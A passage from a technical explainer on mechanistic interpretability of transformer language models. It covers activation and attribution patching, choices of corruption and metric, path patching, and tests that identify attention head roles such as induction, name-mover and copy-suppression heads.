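The routine above is denoising, since it puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising is the reverse, a resample ablation that puts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. It is scored by the share of the gap that the patch destroys, $(\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}})/(\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}})$. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

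The two directions disagree when components interact. If each component only added its own amount to the score, restoring its clean value would raise the score by exactly as much as removing that value lowers it. Heimersheim and Nanda show the disagreement with a component C that reads two others, A and B, and determines the answer. A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C can be an AND gate, which needs both inputs ($C = A \times B$), or an OR gate, which needs only one ($C = \max(A, B)$).

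| | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $1 \times 0 = 0$: no effect | $0 \times 1 = 0$: behaviour breaks |
| OR | $\max(1,0) = 1$: behaviour restored | $\max(0,1) = 1$: no effect |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A. Denoising therefore misses both inputs of an AND, and noising misses both inputs of an OR, although each direction detects C in both cases. This makes it risky to read much into a null result. In the AND case, A holds relevant information, but denoising it leaves the output unchanged because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output in a denoising experiment to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which is wrong in this case.

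Both structures probably occur in real models. An AND arises when a later head depends on both an earlier head and something else, and an OR arises when heads are redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup heads usually make up for only part of a loss, so noising a redundant head still tends to have an effect, though a smaller one. Patching A and B together would reveal either gate, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more.

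Successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit and may also miss components upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron. Its clean activation was computed from clean inputs, so patching it restores the answer even though the head is still corrupted.

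A narrower corruption can reveal them. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", the neuron is missing only what the head would have copied, so patching the head is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda find that denoising is typically not very sensitive and noising is often too sensitive, and that using prompts with only a narrow difference helps with both problems.

### Swapped words and random noise

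There are two common ways to make the corrupted run. One is to replace a word or name with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". The other, from Meng and colleagues, is to keep the prompt and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, which avoids the need for a carefully matched second prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the two methods give the same results, using denoising throughout.

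Their first comparison was on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers, and used each prompt in a pair as the clean one in turn. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as Meng and colleagues had reported. The peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped words.

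Noise sometimes gives less concentrated results than swapped inputs. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition and subtraction problems, swapping the numbers gave up to four times the concentration that noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. So no simple correction would convert one method's results into the other's.

The choice of corruption also affects which heads look important. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small on 500 sentences of the John and Mary type, after corrupting the second mention of the giver. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When the metric was the probability of the right name, swapping names detected one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, and three of the four heads that steer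 where those three attend. Adding noise detected none of the three and two of the four. They also tried date prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". When the metric was logit difference, swapping the start year's last two digits for 01 detected five heads and adding noise detected eight, with only three in common. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had found four of the five heads detected by swapping.

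Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in training, so that some heads stop working as usual. One piece of evidence comes from the head L0H10, which on clean prompts attends from the second mention of a name to the first and helps with the task. With noise, it appeared to hurt performance, and its attention pattern had mostly disappeared, perhaps because, as a first-layer head, it reads the noisy embedding directly.

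Heads much later in the model changed as well. On clean prompts, the three name-copying heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they keep this pattern with the two names reversed. After noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that influence where these heads attend. This closed the whole gap in logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). A low score under noise may therefore mean that the patch repaired one of several things the noise broke, which makes it hard to compare with a low score under swapping.

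They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable pair exists, but they call their evidence about unusual internal states tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise also has a practical weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that at a noise level slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

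Some findings don't depend on the choice of corruption or metric. In a small four-layer model completing Python documentation, Zhang and Nanda found heads L3H0 and L3H6 with both kinds of corruption and all three metrics they tried, and these heads usually had the largest effects. An earlier study had identified them as the heads that move the answer. Most of the other heads on the lists appeared only under some settings. Agreement across corruptions and metrics therefore seems a better guide than any single map.

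### Logit difference and probability

Measuring patching effects by probability can miss heads that push against the right answer, such as L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small, because probability can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped sentences, the originally correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold for detecting a negative head at −0.027. To reach it, L11H10 would have had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability. It scored −0.022 and was missed, although it was easy to detect with the logit difference.

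A stronger corruption makes negative heads even harder to detect when the metric is probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference could still reveal both. With noise as the corruption, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, which leaves more room for it to fall. Researchers therefore can't choose the corruption and the metric independently.

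The same change in logits also changes probability by different amounts depending on where the model starts. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference can raise the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, or from 0.2% to 1.8%. A component that pushes the model past the midpoint therefore looks far more important than one that contributed just as much while the right answer was still unlikely. Accuracy is a more extreme case, since it changes only when the top answer changes. Log probability avoids this problem while the right answer is unlikely, but flattens out once that answer is already the most likely.

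Dividing by a probability is even riskier. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J divided the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's very sharp peaks and traced them mostly to the denominator, which is tiny after a swap and so magnifies the differences between layers.

The choice of metric can change the conclusion. Meng and colleagues had proposed that models recall facts about a subject mainly while processing its last token. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP patching effects over all layers for the last subject token and for the middle ones. With swapped words, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by logit difference.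 The last token still matters under both metrics, but it stands out much less by logit difference.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, with the caveat about damage described above. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics on every run, because this takes little extra computation and disagreements between the metrics are informative. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one. It is useful when there is no single right answer, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

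### What both prompts share

Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. If a head's output is the same in both runs, swapping it changes nothing, however much the model depends on that head. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that deal with the person, but not those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country, because the model uses those equally on both prompts.

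Using a closely matched pair of prompts is mostly an advantage. A model does many things at once on any sentence, and the pair holds most of them constant, which zero ablation can't do. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, a researcher can choose what to vary. Translating the prompt into Italian varies the language, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre varies the landmark, and asking for the country instead of the city varies which fact the model must recall.

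The John and Mary sentence can be changed in similar ways. When Mary becomes the giver, the right answer changes from Mary to John and also moves from the second name to the first. Patching could then pick out a head because it tracks the name or because it tracks the position. If the prompt instead opens with "Mary and John" and Mary gives the bag, the right answer changes to John but is still the second name. One name occurs twice in all of these prompts, so patching between them would miss a head that signals only that some name is repeated. Making a third person, Alice, the giver removes the repetition and would allow patching to detect such a head.

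Some differences between the clean and corrupted prompts barely change the final logit difference. Suppose the corrupted prompt opens with "Mary and John" instead of "John and Mary", and John still gives the bag. The right answer is Mary in both prompts, so their logit differences are almost equal, and the patching score, which divides by the gap between them, divides by nearly zero. To find the components that track position, a researcher needs another measurement, such as how much a name-copying head attends to the first name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such internal metrics for studying one part of a circuit.

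Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of token to corrupt can strongly affect which heads patching detects. When they corrupted the second mention of the giver, every combination of method and metric missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads. When they instead changed only the two names at the start of the sentence, five of the six combinations detected all three heads, but none detected the heads that steer them. The first corruption changes the evidence about which person is the answer, while the second changes which names can be copied. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would find half of the mechanism, with no sign in the results that the rest was missing.

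Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest using narrow prompt pairs to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm a proposed circuit. In either case, the result applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

### Attribution patching

The number of runs needed for patching grows with the number of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs for a single prompt pair.

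Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed for this purpose in 2022, estimates all of those effects at once. Let $f(a)$ be the model's score as a function of one activation $a$ in the clean run. Noising that activation changes the score by $f(a_{\text{corr}}) - f(a_{\text{clean}})$. The first-order Taylor approximation of this change is

$$\hat I(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

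One forward pass on each prompt gives the two values of every activation, and one backward pass from the clean score gives the gradient for every activation. Each estimate is then a dot product. Each prompt pair needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. For denoising, one swaps the two runs and takes the gradient in the corrupted run.

The formula resembles direct logit attribution, but it uses the change in a component's output between two prompts, and its gradient includes paths through later layers.

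The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Kramár and colleagues found two common cases where this assumption fails and an important component looks unimportant.

The softmax in an attention head is one source of error in linear estimates of a patch's effect. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second, giving it an attention weight of 0.998. If a corrupted key makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the softmax is almost flat at 0.998, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$, or 3% of the true change. An estimate from the corrupted run, where the slope is 0.25, overestimates the change as 1.5, about three times its true size.

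The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues combine two corrections in a method they call AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched value and use the gradient only for what comes after:

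$$\hat I_{QK}(a) = \sum_j \left(A_j^{\text{patched}} - A_j^{\text{clean}}\right) \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_j}$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and for a key the sum also runs over every later position that might attend to it. In the two-position example, the correction gives the full drop of 0.498 and approximates only the later layers. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

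GradDrop reduces cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. In the example with a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, if the indirect effect runs through one later layer, dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 2.0. GradDrop averages the absolute values of the estimates from all the passes, so positive and negative effects can no longer cancel completely. A model with 40 layers needs 40 backward passes, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the work.

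Kramár and colleagues describe three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching badly underestimated but GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, as expected if the direct and indirect effects largely cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

Attribution patching works best as a filter. A researcher ranks the components by their estimated effects, then runs ordinary activation patching on them from the top down. Testing a component whose effect was overestimated reveals the error and wastes only one run. But a component whose effect was underestimated may rank too low to be tested, which is why both repairs target missed components.

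Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks, and AtP\* generally improved on it. The methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, so they don't seem to need a matched pair. GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair, but for many pairs they recommend using only the attention correction for parts of attention heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

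A researcher can check for missed components by setting aside the highest-ranked ones and patching random subsets of the rest. The results put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any remaining component.

The approximation is probably less reliable for whole layers and for the residual stream, since larger changes are more likely to leave the region where a straight line fits. This matters little in practice because there are fewer of these components than heads or neurons, so researchers can usually run ordinary patching on them and use the approximation for heads and neurons.

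### A check on Llama-3.1-70B

Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates ranked components but did not report how close the estimated sizes were to the true ones. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) checked both the ranking and the sizes in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 attention heads. The model had to complete sequences of words that followed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Pinier and colleagues scrambled the pattern to make corrupted prompts. On these prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average over the clean prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then estimated the same effects with attribution patching.

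| Comparison of estimated and measured effects | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The Pearson correlation compares effect sizes, so a few heads with very large effects can largely determine it. The Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so swapping the heads in places 3,000 and 3,001 counts as much as swapping the top two. The two correlations probably differ because most of the 5,120 heads have almost no effect on this task, and tiny errors are enough to change their ranks.

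Suppose, as a made-up example, that both methods give two of ten heads effects of 10 and 5, and give the other eight values within 0.1 of zero, in unrelated orders. The Pearson correlation is then above 0.99, while the Spearman correlation averages only 0.49. The low Spearman correlation is unimportant here, because the order of the last eight heads is meaningless under either method.

The overlaps support this reading, since the two methods still agree on about nine in ten of the top 150 heads, which make up 3% of the total. The task also depends on these heads. When Pinier and colleagues set the 125 highest-ranked heads to zero, accuracy on a multiple-choice version fell from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. They then used attribution patching for the other 16 models in their study, but noted that a check on one model doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on others. The check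 also covered only head outputs, whereas the errors that Kramár and colleagues found were especially common among queries and keys.

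## Evidence about function: identifying heads and what they do

Direct logit attribution and activation patching both give each attention head a score. To explain the behaviour, researchers also have to choose which heads to include, trace how those heads feed into each other, and test a hypothesis about what each one does.

### Choosing which heads to keep

When heads are ranked by effect, the effects often shrink gradually, so any cut-off is partly a judgement. In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda looks at the three highest and three lowest heads by direct logit attribution, and later at the ten with the largest patching effects, positive or negative. Wang and colleagues required an effect above 2% for one group of minor heads and call this threshold arbitrary.

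Another option is to keep a fixed share of the heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task in few-shot prompts, which give several solved examples (such as words paired with their opposites) and then a new word to solve. They kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, 20 of 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 of 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version, or about 2% each time. This makes models of different sizes comparable, but it selects the same share of heads however many the task depends on.

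A more informative test is to add heads in order of effect and measure how much of the behaviour comes back. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. Keeping only L9H1 and L8H8 recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads recovered 98.0%. It is reasonable to stop adding heads when recovery levels off. However, this only tests whether the chosen heads are sufficient. If the model took a majority vote among identical heads, any majority would recover all of the behaviour, and the remaining heads would wrongly appear irrelevant.

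Researchers also average over many prompts (more than 200 pairs in Wang and colleagues' experiments) so that the ranking of heads doesn't depend on the quirks of one sentence. But if a head raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest, its signed effects cancel in the average, which is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer measures that can't cancel, such as average KL divergence. Todd and colleagues averaged over tasks as well as prompts, which favours heads with a general role. A head that adds 0.2 to the probability of the right answer on one of 40 tasks and nothing on the rest averages only 0.005. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) instead chooses heads separately for each task.

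### Path patching

Ordinary patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out. It takes an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender (the head under study) and a set of receivers, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt, holding every other head at its original value. Let the MLP layers and LayerNorm recompute.
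3. Record the input that each receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing held fixed, inserting the recorded inputs at the receivers. Everything after the receivers recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through an intermediate head. Suppose the sender $h$ outputs 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the new one. A middle head $p$ outputs half of $h$, the receiver $r$ outputs $h + p$, and the final score is $r + h$. On the original prompt, $p = 1$, $r = 3$ and the score is 5. Ordinary patching of $h$ reduces $p$, $r$ and the score to 0, a drop of 5. Path patching from $h$ to $r$ keeps $p$ at 1, so $r$ falls to 1. The output still receives the original $h = 2$, so the score is 3, a drop of 2. The direct route from $h$ to the output accounts for another 2, and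 the route through $p$ for the last 1. In a real model the drops may not add up to the total, because attention and MLP layers are not linear.

For the new prompts, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of three-name sentences as in their mean ablations, so a large drop means the route is important. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Unlike direct logit attribution, this measurement recomputes LayerNorm and includes any route through MLP layers.

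GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The later head in each pair has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible routes between heads, without counting token positions separately. Researchers avoid testing most of these routes by working backwards from the logits and only testing routes into heads they have already found.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to claims about whole sets of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

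$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

where all four $x$'s are the same input. Each copy belongs to one path, so a researcher can change the input on that path alone. To test the claim that $f_1$ ignores what $f_0$ wrote, one replaces only $x_3$ with a different prompt and checks that the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues disturb a route they think matters and look for damage, whereas this test disturbs every path that the hypothesis leaves out and looks for the absence of damage. The result is the proportion explained:

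$$1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the left-out paths get the new input}}{\text{average change when all paths get it}}$$

### Routes through the query, key and value

A receiver head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value inputs, and path patching can target each one separately. Patching a sender into the query changes which keys match at the head's current position. Patching into the key at an earlier position changes how well that position matches the query, and patching into the value there changes the information the head moves to the current position.

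Induction heads show why this separation is useful. These heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "athan" as the next token. According to the standard explanation by Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "athan" to the token before it and records at the "athan" position that the previous token was "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head's query matches this information in the key, so the head attends to "athan", and its value adds "athan" to the prediction. On this account, the query needs only the current token, the key needs only what the previous-token head wrote, and the value needs only the token at the attended position.

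Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims in a two-layer, attention-only model trained on web text. They then relaxed the claims to allow the same tokens to arrive through other first-layer heads as well.

| Input to the induction heads | Explained by the standard account | Explained after relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
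| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The relaxed claims helped a lot with the value and query but hardly with the key, so the missing information had to come from further back. One first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which would let the induction heads match a repeated phrase instead of a single repeated token. Allowing a window of three tokens for the query and key raised the combined figure to 55.2%.

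Much of the remainder came from a second function of L1H5, one of the induction heads. The head also seemed to raise the probability of tokens just because they had appeared earlier, such as a surname in a news story, without any repeated phrase leading up to them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting. On text where copying an earlier token helps, the induction account left 0.777 of a total effect of 1.444 unexplained, compared with 0.219 of 0.907 on text suited to induction. Adding the paths that parroting requires brought the proportion explained to 73.5%. If they had tested L1H5 only on repeated phrases, "induction head" would have looked like a complete description.

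### Patching where a head looks or what it carries

Activation patching can also split a head in two without tracing its inputs. Write $A_j$ and $v_j$ for the head's attention weight on position $j$ and the value there in the clean run, and $A'_j$ and $v'_j$ for the same quantities in the corrupted run. Restoring the head's whole output changes it by

$$\sum_j A_j v_j - \sum_j A'_j v'_j = \sum_j (A_j - A'_j)\,v'_j + \sum_j A'_j\,(v_j - v'_j) + \sum_j (A_j - A'_j)(v_j - v'_j)$$

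Patching only the attention pattern gives the first sum on the right, and patching only the values gives the second. The third appears only when both change at the same position, and it can be the whole effect. For example, a head might attend fully to a position with value 3 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, the value there is 0 and the head attends instead to positions whose values are 0 in both runs. Restoring only the attention pattern or only the values leaves the output at 0, while restoring both gives 3.

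Nanda patched the attention pattern and the values separately for every head in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The two effects roughly added up to the effect of patching the whole output, so the third sum seems small there. Only the attention pattern mattered for L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 in the earlier layers and L9H9, L10H7 and L11H10 near the end, while only the values mattered for L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 in between.

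The values of the late heads would matter if the two prompts differed in the first two names. Here, the names that L9H9 copies come before the changed word, so their values are the same in both runs, and all the difference has to come from which name the head attends to. The middle heads, however, attend to the second mention of the giver, which is where the prompts differ.

### Tests of a head's role

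Once researchers know where a head sits and which half of it matters, they guess at its function and look for a test that could prove the guess wrong. Wang and colleagues guessed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The heads' average attention to the right name was 0.59. To test for copying, they compared how much each head attended to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This supports the guess because, if the heads were using other information at those positions, more attention to a name would not reliably have moved the output further towards that name.

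The copy score tests whether a head's weights support copying. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and passed the result through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. A sample counts as a success if the name is among the top five tokens. All three heads succeeded on more than 95% of 1,000 samples, while the average head succeeded on less than 20%. To test L10H7 and L11H10 for suppression, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix. These two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

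A head that carries a position or a grammatical cue would normally fail this test, because its output need not point towards the name it read. A head that copies the name in a form that later layers have to decode would normally fail too, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A success shows only what the head would write if it attended to a name, and its attention pattern is needed to show whether it does.

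The simpler head types have a test that doesn't involve language at all. Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random, repeated the sequence once, and measured three averages of the attention weight $A_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$:

- The previous-token score is the average of $A_{i,\,i-1}$, the attention to the token just before.
- The duplicate-token score is the average of $A_{i,\,i-100}$ over the second half, the attention to the earlier copy of the same token.
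- The induction score is the average of $A_{i,\,i-99}$ over the second half, the attention to the token that followed the earlier copy.

Random tokens have no grammar or meaning to guide attention, so a high score must come from position or repetition. A head that spread its attention evenly would have duplicate-token and induction scores of about 0.007. In Nanda's version of the test, L2H2 has a previous-token score of 0.482, a duplicate-token score of zero and an induction score of 0.002, so it is almost certainly a previous-token head. L0H1 has a duplicate-token score of only 0.132, but Wang and colleagues found it among the top three heads on that measure.

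The induction score measures only attention, so it can't establish on its own that a head is an induction head. Nanda points out that some heads attend to the right token and then lower its logit. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured whether L5H5 and L6H9 raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and both were among the 20 heads contributing most to the next-token prediction. They list other checks they had no time to run, including whether the OV matrices of their duplicate-token heads copy position information.

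The test can also miss a head with a narrow role. L0H10 appeared to detect duplicates in the John and Mary sentences but did not stand out on random tokens. On ordinary web text, it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier occurrence. Random sequences contain few names, so the test was unlikely to reveal this.

Several types of head now recur often enough to have names:

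| Type | Where it attends | What it writes | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before | Which token that was | Previous-token score |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | That the token is repeated, and where | Duplicate-token score |
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy | That token, as a prediction | Induction score, plus a check for copying |
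| Name mover | A name that could be the answer | The same name, as a prediction | Copy score |
| Copy-suppressing | A token the model already predicts | A lower logit for that token | Copy score with the sign reversed |
| Inhibition | A position that holds a cue | A signal that steers later heads' attention | Path patching into later heads' queries |
| Function-vector | The answers in solved examples | A representation of the task | Adding its output to an unrelated prompt |

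Nanda's warning about attention patterns applies to the inhibition heads in the John and Mary task. These heads attend to the second "John", but their attention pattern doesn't show what information they pass on. Wang and colleagues swapped in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed either the name or its position, and found that the heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

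### One function behind two names

By 2023, researchers called heads that lower the logit of the right answer negative name movers on the John and Mary task and anti-induction heads on repeated text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that both names describe the same function. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small give "love" a high score as the next word. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the John and Mary sentence, the same action looks like a mistake because the name that earlier heads copied is the right answer.

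They tested this on general web text rather than on sentences built for one task. They sampled from the 5% of completions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's reduction in the model's loss. In 80% of the samples, a single word from the context was one of the model's top ten predictions just before the head acted, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

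McDougall and colleagues next examined the weights, using the output of the first MLP layer as each token's embedding. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, its OV matrix puts that token among the ten it suppresses most. To test the QK matrix, they used a predicted token as the query and every token in the vocabulary as a possible key. The predicted token itself was the best match 95.72% of the time. They also checked whether the head could have been simply matching similar vectors, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The match was much weaker when they used a token's embedding as the query instead of a prediction of that token.

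Finally they deleted everything in the head that the hypothesis doesn't need. They kept only the outputs from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and within those, only the part that lowers the logit of the source token itself. Mean ablation replaced the rest. They scored the result by

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

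where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% on the completions where ablating the head did the most damage. Most of the loss came from the restriction on what the head writes, since restricting only where it attends still explained 95.2%.

This evidence supports a head's name much more strongly than a good score on one task does. It still leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. Analysing this one head, out of the model's 144, also took a whole paper.

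### Whether a role carries over to other tasks

Todd and colleagues found heads whose function the repeated-token scores would not have revealed. They scrambled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task, $\bar a$, and measured how much the probability $f$ of the right answer $y$ rose:

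$$f(\text{scrambled prompt} \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\text{scrambled prompt})[y]$$

The highest-scoring heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them don't attend like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens, so it would be wrong to call them all induction heads based on this pattern alone.

To test whether these heads carry the task, Todd and colleagues added up their average outputs and inserted the sum, which they call a function vector, into prompts with no examples. They used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2. Inserting the average of the entire residual stream at one layer raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector for opposites also worked inside ordinary sentences. When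 asked to complete a sentence about what a word usually means, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

That seems to be good evidence that the role is general, at least for those models. A later paper, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), adapts the same head-scoring procedure to prompts that specify the task without solved examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task deviates from a predicted average, which takes one forward pass per prompt and no scrambled version. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* applied function vectors to the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 16 to 80 heads per model, but had not yet made a Gemma 3 model perform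 a task without examples this way. Gemma 3 may lack such heads, or the method for extracting the vector may need changing.

A head can keep its usual attention pattern while the model uses its output for something different, so a label such as "induction head" may not describe what the head contributes to a task. Nanda thought it odd to find induction heads in the John and Mary circuit, since nothing in the task depends on what followed the first "John". He suggests that the model already had these heads and reused them because they respond only to repeated tokens. They attend where induction heads normally do, but Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the earlier name.

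Merullo and colleagues tested for this kind of overlap in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) by comparing the John and Mary task with one about the colours of objects. Their interventions gave evidence that the two tasks share computational steps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports that Nainani and colleagues later varied the wording of the John and Mary prompts and found that the circuit was reused with extra input connections. It cautions against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. In its own experiments, heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had some effect on natural-language prompts. But both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might evaluate the evidence or might only help produce the answer. Similarly, if two tasks both end by copying a word from the prompt, the heads they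 share might only do the copying.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Path patching into a head's query or key can show which components affect where it attends, but not what information they send it. It also needs a second prompt and many runs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++ (for attention-causal communication), which works from a single forward pass on one prompt.

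Before the softmax, a head's attention score from position $d$ to position $s$ is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. The stream $x_d$ is a sum of component outputs $o_i$, so the score splits twice:

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_i \sum_k (o_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

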